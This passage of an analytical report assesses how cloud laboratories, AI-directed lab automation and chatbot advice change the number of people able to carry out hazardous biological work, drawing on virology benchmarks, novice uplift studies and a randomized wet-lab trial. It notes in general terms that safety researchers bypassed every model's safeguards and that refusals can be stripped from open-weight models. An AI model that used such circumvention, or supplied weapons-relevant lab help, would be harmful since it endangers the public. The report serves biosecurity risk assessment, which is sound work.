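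| Cloud laboratory | the company's robots, which staff load and maintain | bench skill for procedures the robots can perform | designing the experiment and recognising failure |
| Self-driving laboratory | robots, with staff to load and maintain them | choosing each next experiment | setting the goal, and building or adapting the system |

Contract laboratories still depend on their staff's bench skill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described their work as essentially "a labor-intensive manual service", even where robots help.

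In a cloud laboratory, the user specifies an experiment in software, robots run it, and the user downloads the data. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) found that users still need laboratory experience to define an experiment's purpose and foresee where it might fail. Users also can't watch the work in person, so they may notice mistakes later than they would at the bench. The robots can't perform every technique.

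Some people use the terms "cloud laboratory" and "self-driving laboratory" interchangeably. Carnegie Mellon University, which has its own cloud laboratory, distinguishes them by function. A cloud laboratory gives remote access, while a self-driving one uses AI to decide which experiments to run. One facility can do both. In the self-driving cycle described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), software picks an experiment based on what it has learned so far and translates it into instructions for the machines. The machines run it, and the results inform the next choice.

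These systems depend on engineers whom the user may never meet. *LAP* (2026) gives the example of a materials laboratory with 16 types of device, each of which needed its own hand-coded connection to the central software. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering. Bai and colleagues built a system that designs and configures its own laboratory, and tested it by making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. If that approach spreads, laboratories will need fewer engineers. But as of November 2026, *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) still classed fully autonomous laboratories as a "grand challenge".

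AI coding agents also reduce the skill needed to run or rebuild biological software, though this helps with the computer work and not the bench work.

### Facilities, customers and prices

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories differ widely because people count different things. A podcast guest recently put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred". *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post from March 2026, disputes this and lists only three main commercial providers open to outside scientists: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. A 2025 RAND report identified 15 "cloud lab organizations" worldwide, but according to the post, most seem to be internal platforms that a scientist or start-up couldn't use. According to *LAP*, the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium has a network of more than 30 partner self-driving laboratories. Belonging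 to that network doesn't make a laboratory open to the public, however.

The number of open providers has hardly grown. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) covered Emerald, Strateos and Arctoris. The 2026 post leaves Arctoris out of its main list because it is more specialised and less autonomous. Neither list is a complete count, but by the stricter standard there were two providers in August 2022 and three in March 2026. Strateos had also been shifting towards installing its software at clients' own sites.

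Nobody publishes customer numbers. The post says only that Emerald and Ginkgo each serve few customers, as far as its author knows.

Prices are easier to find but hard to compare. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here*, wrote that Emerald and Strateos in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play". But Emerald's contracts reportedly started above $250,000 a year in March 2026. Ginkgo opened its own service that month, with remote access to more than 70 instruments, according to a company press release carried by Barchart, *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure*. By July, Ginkgo Cloud Lab listed most of its services at $39 to $199 per sample, with results in five days to three weeks.

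The two prices are for different products, so the gap between them doesn't show a general collapse in price. An Emerald contract covers a wide range of equipment for a year, while Ginkgo's list prices are for a short menu of standard tests, mostly for making and measuring proteins. Trying a cloud laboratory has become much cheaper for anyone who wants one of those tests. For other work, the post describes a long consultation process that is probably worthwhile only for people who need to test many molecules or repeat one procedure many times.

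Public funding is rising faster than the number of providers. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend up to $100 million on a network of programmable cloud laboratories. In 2026 it announced $400 million over four years. A bill before Congress, summarised in NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), would direct NSF to set up a national network for producing biological data. These sums suggest there will be more facilities in a few years, but they don't show who will be able to use them.

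Robot sales are also a poor guide. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports that sales of robots for diagnostics and medical laboratory analysis rose 610% in 2024, but these robots mostly process patients' samples. The federation also warns against extrapolating from its sample to the whole industry, according to Wiley Industry News' *Global boom in service robots* (2025).

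### OpenAI's cloning study

Two experiments by OpenAI are the best-documented cases of AI directing biological laboratory work. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes one, which OpenAI conducted with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. They chose a harmless example of molecular cloning, a routine method in which scientists put a piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria copy it. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, proposed changes to the standard procedure.

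The procedure has two stages, and GPT-5 worked on each separately. For one stage, it proposed 44 variants over five rounds and saw the best results of each round before proposing the next. For the other, it proposed 13 variants in a single round. Scientists tested every variant and counted the bacterial colonies that grew. They gave GPT-5 no guidance beyond answering clarifying questions.

Together, the best variants produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA. OpenAI confirmed this figure in three repeat experiments. The repeats mattered because the initial screen had measured each variant only once, and many promising variants did less well when the scientists retested them. Most of the improvement came from one good suggestion in a single batch of 13, which produced a 36-fold gain. The five rounds in which the AI learned from its results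 accounted for a 2.6-fold gain.

Human scientists carried out the protocols, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) also reported, so the study didn't replace any bench skill. A more efficient procedure might be more likely to work even when done clumsily, which would let some people succeed who would otherwise have failed, but the study included no beginners and so can't show whether this happens.

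A smaller test did replace human hands, using a robot built by Red Queen Bio and a company called Robot on Rails that takes instructions in plain English. The robot ran both the standard procedure and an early improved version. The improved version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot ran it, and 2.39 times as well when people did. OpenAI describes this as 89% of human performance, but the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower throughout. If a scientist got 1,000 colonies from the standard procedure and 2,390 from the improved one, the robot would have got roughly 100 and 213. The robot was therefore nearly as good as a person for finding out which procedure works better, but much worse for getting a large yield.

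### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The second project used robots for most of the routine work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and asked it to reduce the cost of making proteins in an extract of broken-up cells rather than in living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the full account in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The test protein was a harmless one that glows green. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of several dozen recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results.

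After six rounds in six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best earlier recipe ($698), which another team published in 2025. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein. The six rounds covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates for the whole project.

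Smith and colleagues write that human work was "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their own account includes a good deal more:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed. GPT-5 could only fill in recipes within limits that people had set.
- When early measurements varied too much, staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed how they prepared them.
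- Staff made the cell extract, and improved both it and the DNA partway through.
- The $422 comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which staff ran by hand. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre.

Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, but all 480 designs had already passed an automatic check. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the project needed in each round, because some failed.

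It is also unclear how much GPT-5 contributed. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model first had access to the internet, data analysis tools and the other team's paper, but the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time. Smith and colleagues compared their result with a published recipe rather than with what human experts could have achieved using the same robots, so part of the gain may come from running so many experiments.

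The project shows that AI can direct a large amount of routine work in a laboratory that specialists have built and maintain. It is much weaker evidence that someone without those specialists could do the same. OpenAI itself says laboratory work still involves practical details that "need experienced operators", and 46 of the paper's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo.

### Higher output and wider access

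Automation can increase the number of experiments each capable person completes, or the number of capable people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people can do a certain kind of experiment and each completes 10 a year. A service that lets each of them complete 80 raises the yearly total from 100,000 to 800,000 without enlarging the pool. A service that instead lets 70,000 more people complete 10 each reaches the same total by enlarging the pool.

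Most published measures are of output. An undated promotional page from Amazon Web Services claims that a scientist using Emerald can run five to eight times as many experiments as in a traditional laboratory. Even if that is accurate, it describes people who were already scientists. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Brown, Kuo and Adesiji, 2025) reviews a more careful measure used by researchers who study self-driving laboratories, the acceleration factor. It compares how many experiments different selection methods need to reach the same goal. If one method needs 1,000 experiments and another needs 100, the factor is ten. That would save an expert 900 experiments but wouldn't help someone who couldn't set up the system.

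Even as a measure of output, the number of experiments has no consistent unit. The London DNA Foundry could build and test about 15,000 genetic designs a day in 2019, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project averaged about 200 protein recipes a day. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether automation became faster or slower, because they count different things, and the first is a capacity while the second is what a single project did.

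Hours of human work per result would be a better measure, since they would fall as machines took over. There is no good public series of such data. On this, the Ginkgo paper says only that materials, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Staff could still be working many hours if the materials are expensive.

Canty, Bennett and colleagues treat speed and access as separate aims in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, and discuss shared central facilities as one way to improve access. A direct test of access would give beginners a harmless task, with some using a cloud laboratory and others an ordinary bench, and compare how many in each group finished. Neither OpenAI study did this. Until someone does, any estimate of how much these laboratories enlarge the capable pool is a guess, though the effect is probably small because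 so few outsiders use them.

### Companies that can check their customers

Paid services also differ from other tools because a company stands between the customer and the result. Brockmann and colleagues report that cloud laboratories generally ask users for personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information. According to the forum post, providers also ask about a customer's protocol and goals. A person working alone at a bench faces no such questions. Outsourcing can therefore remove a need for skill while adding a point of control.

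The checks mainly affect people who need the service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of a group could do some task unaided and another 2% could do it only by outsourcing. With no checks, the share who could get it done rises from 1% to 3%. If checks stop nine in ten of the people who depend on the service, it rises to only 1.2%. Good checks can therefore prevent most of the growth that outsourcing would cause, but they do little to shrink the existing pool, because people who can already do the work don't have to use the service.

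It is uncertain how well current checks work. Brockmann and colleagues call screening limited, and there are no public figures on how many orders providers refuse or should have refused. They also point out that a cloud laboratory would usually help with only certain steps of a weapons programme. The post rates the current risk from cloud laboratories as low and describes contract laboratories, where people do the work, as a greater concern. It recommends that all providers follow common standards for checking both the customer and the requested work.

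## What AI adds in tests on paper

Robots and contract laboratories do work that people would otherwise do by hand, while AI chatbots supply advice. Researchers can measure how good that advice is without a laboratory by setting written questions or computer tasks and comparing the scores of people and AI models. These tests leave little doubt that expert-level advice on virology problems became easy to get during 2024 and 2025. They are much weaker evidence about how many people could finish dangerous work with that help.

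The simplest studies test a model alone and compare its score with experts' scores, which shows how good the available advice is. Other studies give novices the same tasks with AI or with only the internet, to see whether untrained people can get good advice out of a model and recognise it. A few make the same comparison with experts, to see whether AI helps people who already know most of what they need. Only the last two kinds of study measure uplift, because they compare people with and without AI.

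### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), the best-known test of models working alone. The questions are about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, recruited 68 virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience each and an average of nearly six years. They wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. All concern standard methods that virologists use in beneficial research, and SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous.

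To set the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the areas they had named as their expertise. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who later gave the same test to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and help from colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

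Scores have risen since. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on Anthropic's own version of the test.

The experts' average is low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must pick out every correct one to score. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, someone who gets 74% of statements right will get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵), and someone who gets 85% right will do so 44% of the time. On those assumptions, a model with double the experts' score would get only 11 more statements right in every hundred.

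Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that the correct answers represent what several virologists agreed on, and a model has learned from the writing of a whole field, while each expert knows only part of it. The virologists who took the test also had to work alone, whereas in a real laboratory they would have shown a colleague the picture. The test therefore compares a model with a single expert, and a laboratory full of specialists might do much better than 22%.

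The result still matters for the pool of capable people, because someone working in secret has no colleagues to ask. Much of the test covers knowledge that virologists pass on in conversation and seldom write down. The test is good evidence that AI models can supply a lot of this tacit knowledge, but it provides no evidence about physical skill.

### Novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested whether 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments could use good advice.

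Ten of them had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They worked through written questions in six task sets over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer computer task and was randomly assigned to work with or without AI. People with AI could consult several models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People without it had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

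These are the average scores that Zhang and colleagues give for the eight task sets:

| Task set | Time limit | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
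| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 1.5 hours | | 42.2% | | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 4 hours | | 27.8% | | 10.7% |
| World Class Biology (short answers) | 6 hours | | | | |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding; one of three tasks) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | | |
| Long-Form Virology (several linked computer tasks) | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | | |

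Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts without it on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

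This effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on how researchers chose the questions. SecureBio had already removed every virology question that a non-expert could answer with a web search, so novices with only the internet were bound to do badly on that test. A real project also includes many problems that a search would solve, and AI would help less with those.

The exception in the table supports this. For the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper, and AI then made no clear difference. They suggest that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may come from finding the right material. (The researchers also left out part of the instructions for this task by accident, and some models refused to answer, so it's a weak test either way.)

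The small number of people is a bigger limitation. All the results from the six written sets come from the same ten novices, and some of the 57 participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this removed a reason to cheat. It also removed a reason to try hard, so someone with a strong motive might get more out of both AI and the internet.

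### Why novices often did worse than the model

On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, and novices would usually have done better by copying the model's answer every time. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat even the best model, which scored 21.1%.

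Uplift could therefore grow without any new model. If people learn to trust the better answers, or to ask better questions, their scores will move towards the model's. A trial of first-time users may understate what the same people would achieve after a year of practice.

Deferring to the model hurts novices when it is wrong, though, and they are poorly placed to notice. When participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. On a test, a person who gets an answer wrong loses one mark and moves on, but in a project a wrong answer can waste weeks or end the work.

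### Writing a feasible protocol

A protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, is closer to real work than a multiple-choice answer because its parts have to fit together. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison of non-experts writing virology protocols. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

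That does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if $p_0$ is the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = 4.7 \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The same ratio of odds can describe very different changes:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
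| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The institute's report gives only the ratio, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the actual result. In a group of 1,000, about 150 more people would be able to write a feasible protocol in the top row, and about 340 more in the middle row.

The institute scores the feasibility of protocols from 1 to 10 and treats anything below 5 as missing something essential. It checked this scale by having people carry out selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory, which is a better check than most on-paper tests get. But a feasible protocol is one that could work in competent hands, and writing one doesn't make a person competent to carry it out.

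### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic set a harder version of this task for biologists in 2026 and published the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult piece of published virology. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

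| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The version of Mythos Preview in the trial had no safeguards, so refusals did not limit anyone's results. Anthropic reports that biologists using it did significantly better than those with only the internet. Here too, the model alone did about as well as people working with it.

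No participant in this trial wrote a complete protocol, even with AI. The best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6, and only two participants using Mythos Preview had fewer than four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Going from seven critical failures to four is real progress, but the protocol still fails.

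With groups this small, differences between models are hard to interpret. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group averaged with Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. That may explain part of the gap, and chance may explain the rest.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much Mythos Preview would help, from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists said the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. If that is right, novices will overrate the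 help they get. The specialists also found that the model tended to elaborate on a flawed idea without challenging it, and an expert is more likely than a novice to catch the flaw.

### What a company's threshold says about who gets help

Companies use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree, make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources make new weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19.

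Only the lower threshold, which covers people like the STEM graduates in Righetti's estimate, is mainly about the size of the pool. The higher threshold is about what already capable teams could achieve, so a model could cross it without increasing the number of people able to do known work.

Anthropic's judgments during 2026 were:

| Model | Date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
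| Mythos Preview | April | hard to be confident; safeguards applied | not crossed |
| Mythos 5 | June | treated as crossed | not crossed, but much less clear |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | treated as crossed | not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | | not crossed |

In June Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, though it judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. The September entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

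The "not crossed" entries are less comparable than they look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, records a change to the higher threshold, so the company judged later models against a slightly different standard from earlier ones. The evidence has also become more subjective, because Mythos Preview passed many of the tests that a computer can mark and Anthropic had to rely more on experts' opinions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, criticises the September judgment for depending on a small number of experts with no third party to check it.

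Neither threshold converts into a number of people. Anthropic attaches no percentage to "significantly help", whereas Righetti assumed a percentage improvement in the AI scenario. Anthropic also compares its models with the tools available in 2023, so a model can count as a significant help even if it adds little to what last year's models offered. Treating a threshold as crossed is also partly a precaution. Anthropic had no trial showing that STEM graduates could finish the work with Mythos 5. The protocol trial, which it used as evidence about known weapons, tested only biologists with PhD-level training. If the biologists fail, people with less training would probably fail too, but if they succeed, that doesn't show that a STEM graduate could do the same.

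### Access follows its own curve

Test scores measure what a model can do, usually with few or no safeguards. The number of people who can get help from the model depends on who has access to it and which questions it will answer, and either can change while the model stays the same.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards between releases. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but still blocked dual-use work such as virology. The aim was to stop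 blocking harmless requests, and the change let many more people get help with ordinary biology, although the model had not improved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says this is difficult because beneficial and harmful uses are often hard to tell apart.

It is uncertain how well safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way around them in every system it has tested, but the effort required has risen. An expert needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer on the later one. Safeguards like the later model's hold back beginners more than skilled attackers, and beginners account for most of the projected growth in the pool.

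Zhang and colleagues' result is less reassuring, since 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. (This and several other percentages in the paper fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so some were probably counted more than once.) The two findings are compatible because many of the test questions were about standard laboratory methods, which most safeguards in mid-2025 probably let through, whereas the institute was trying to extract answers that companies had decided to block.

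Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to control. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that others have downloaded. The main limit on access is therefore how long these models take to catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the delay at four to eight months as of the third quarter of 2025, and said it had shrunk over the previous two years. The lower figure comes from a broad index of test scores, and the higher one from the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete.

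Both figures describe general ability, and the delay in any one field could be shorter or longer. It might be longer, for example, if developers leave some of that field's material out of the training data. The institute mentions early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills without losing useful ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. As with the spread of laboratory techniques, researchers can measure the delay only for closed models that an open model has already matched, so the average leaves out any unusually long delays.

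Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January a closed model gains an ability that 10,000 people want to use for some restricted task, and that safeguards stop all but 500 of them. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, all 10,000 can get the help in May. If it takes eight months, they can get it in September. Stronger safeguards would reduce the number who get through early from 500, but they wouldn't change when everyone else gets access. Safeguards provide time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

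### Why a score is not a head count

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pool of people who could get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. Their results support this as a claim about knowledge. Estimating the number of capable people also requires knowing how many of those who gain the knowledge already have everything else they need, and no test on paper measures that.

In an invented example, 5,000 of 100,000 people know enough to do a certain laboratory task, and AI raises that number to 17,000, much like the rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found. Only 2,000 of the 100,000 have the necessary hand skills, so at most 2,000 can do the task.

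| Where the 2,000 people with hand skills are | Capable without AI | Capable with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 5,000 who already knew enough | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Spread evenly through the 100,000 | 100 | 340 |
| All among the 12,000 who learn enough from AI | 0 | 2,000 |

Knowledge improves by the same amount in every row, but the capable pool grows by 0, 240 or 2,000 people. The first row probably fits complete beginners best, because people usually learn the theory and the hand skills in the same place. In the one large trial in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. The last row better fits biologists or technicians who are good at bench work but have never worked in the specialty concerned. There are far fewer of them than novices, but written advice may be the main thing they lack.

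## A randomized trial of novices in a real laboratory

The one large trial of AI help in a wet lab took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI adds to laboratory biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one novice in seventeen finished the main sequence of tasks, and that those with AI did no better than those without it.

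This trial is the best public evidence on whether AI makes untrained people able to do technical work. It suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

### How the trial worked

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, about a third studied another technical subject, and the rest studied humanities or something else. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work.

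Each person worked alone on five tasks: a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) together model the work of building a virus from its published sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and could try as often as they liked. The materials were low-risk, and the researchers chose tasks whose products didn't combine into anything dangerous.

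An independent statistician assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, using random numbers from a public source that nobody in the trial could predict. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. They started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but software blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask another person for help. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

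Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, with completion of the core sequence as the main outcome. This guarded against choosing a measure of success after seeing the data, when researchers can usually find something that looks like an effect. The team registered a detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts learned who had been in which group. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two coordinators with no part in the judging mixed the two groups' samples together.

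After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task because the supplies they had given participants made the original mark unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before unblinding, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour one group.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. Excluding them could have distorted the comparison, since people who give up are often those who were failing. The main analysis therefore kept all 153 people and treated the 25 as non-completers, although the published totals imply that four of them still received credit for growing cells. A second planned analysis covered only the 128 people who met the attendance rule.

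### Four successes against five

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core sequence | 5 | 4 |
| Success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues compare the groups with a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, and 2 would mean that it doubled the success rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or having multiplied it by about 2.6.

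The range is this wide because so few people succeeded. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.65$$

Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by $e^{1.96 \times 0.65}$, or about 3.6, gives a range of 0.22 to 2.8, close to the published one. Almost all of the 0.65 comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, the terms for the numbers of successes, and very little comes from the group sizes. Among the same 153 participants, 53 people succeeded at growing cells with AI and 42 without, and the same formula gives a narrower range of 0.97 to 1.60. If two more people in the AI group had finished the core sequence, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

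Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and most outside forecasters also expected AI to help more than it did. At the success rate they actually saw, the trial would probably not have detected a near doubling in the number of people who could finish. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

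The trial is evidence against the largest effects. The AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse, and a 95% interval calculated from the same counts runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier built an AI scenario that assumed a trial would find a ten-point gain among STEM graduates. A gain of that size lies outside the interval, although this trial isn't an exact test of the assumption because it used undergraduates and harmless tasks.

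Success was strongly concentrated in the same people. The two harder core tasks each had success rates of 12% to 18%, depending on the group. If passing one were independent of passing the other, about four people in the trial would have passed both, but nine passed both and also grew cells. Multiplying the separate success rates would therefore have underestimated the number who finished by more than half.

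### Results beyond the main one

The other analyses are more favourable to AI, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers planned some of them and added others after seeing how few people had finished.

| Analysis | Status | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | planned, main outcome | ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | planned, secondary | 68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059 |
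| Growing cells, those who met the attendance rule | planned, supporting | 79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025 |
| Time taken to succeed at growing cells | planned, exploratory | about six days sooner, P = 0.02 |
| Whether some kinds of people gained more | mostly planned, exploratory | no clear differences |
| Progress through the steps of each task | exploratory | ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
| All five tasks pooled | added afterwards | ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

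Growing cells is the strongest case for a real benefit. A P value of 0.059 means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a P value roughly twice as high. The researchers also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 5% would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. The result still suggests a benefit, as do the faster times, although those come from the same people doing the same task.

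Most people in both groups passed the warm-up. On the other three tasks, success rates ranged from 7% to 18%. The AI group was slightly ahead in two and slightly behind in one, and none of the differences was significant.

#### The pooled estimate

Because each hard task had so few successes, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks at once. It allows AI's effect to vary from task to task, but treats the effects as related, so a strong result on one task raises the estimates for the rest. It also allows for some people being more skilled than others. The estimate for a "typical" task of this kind is a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

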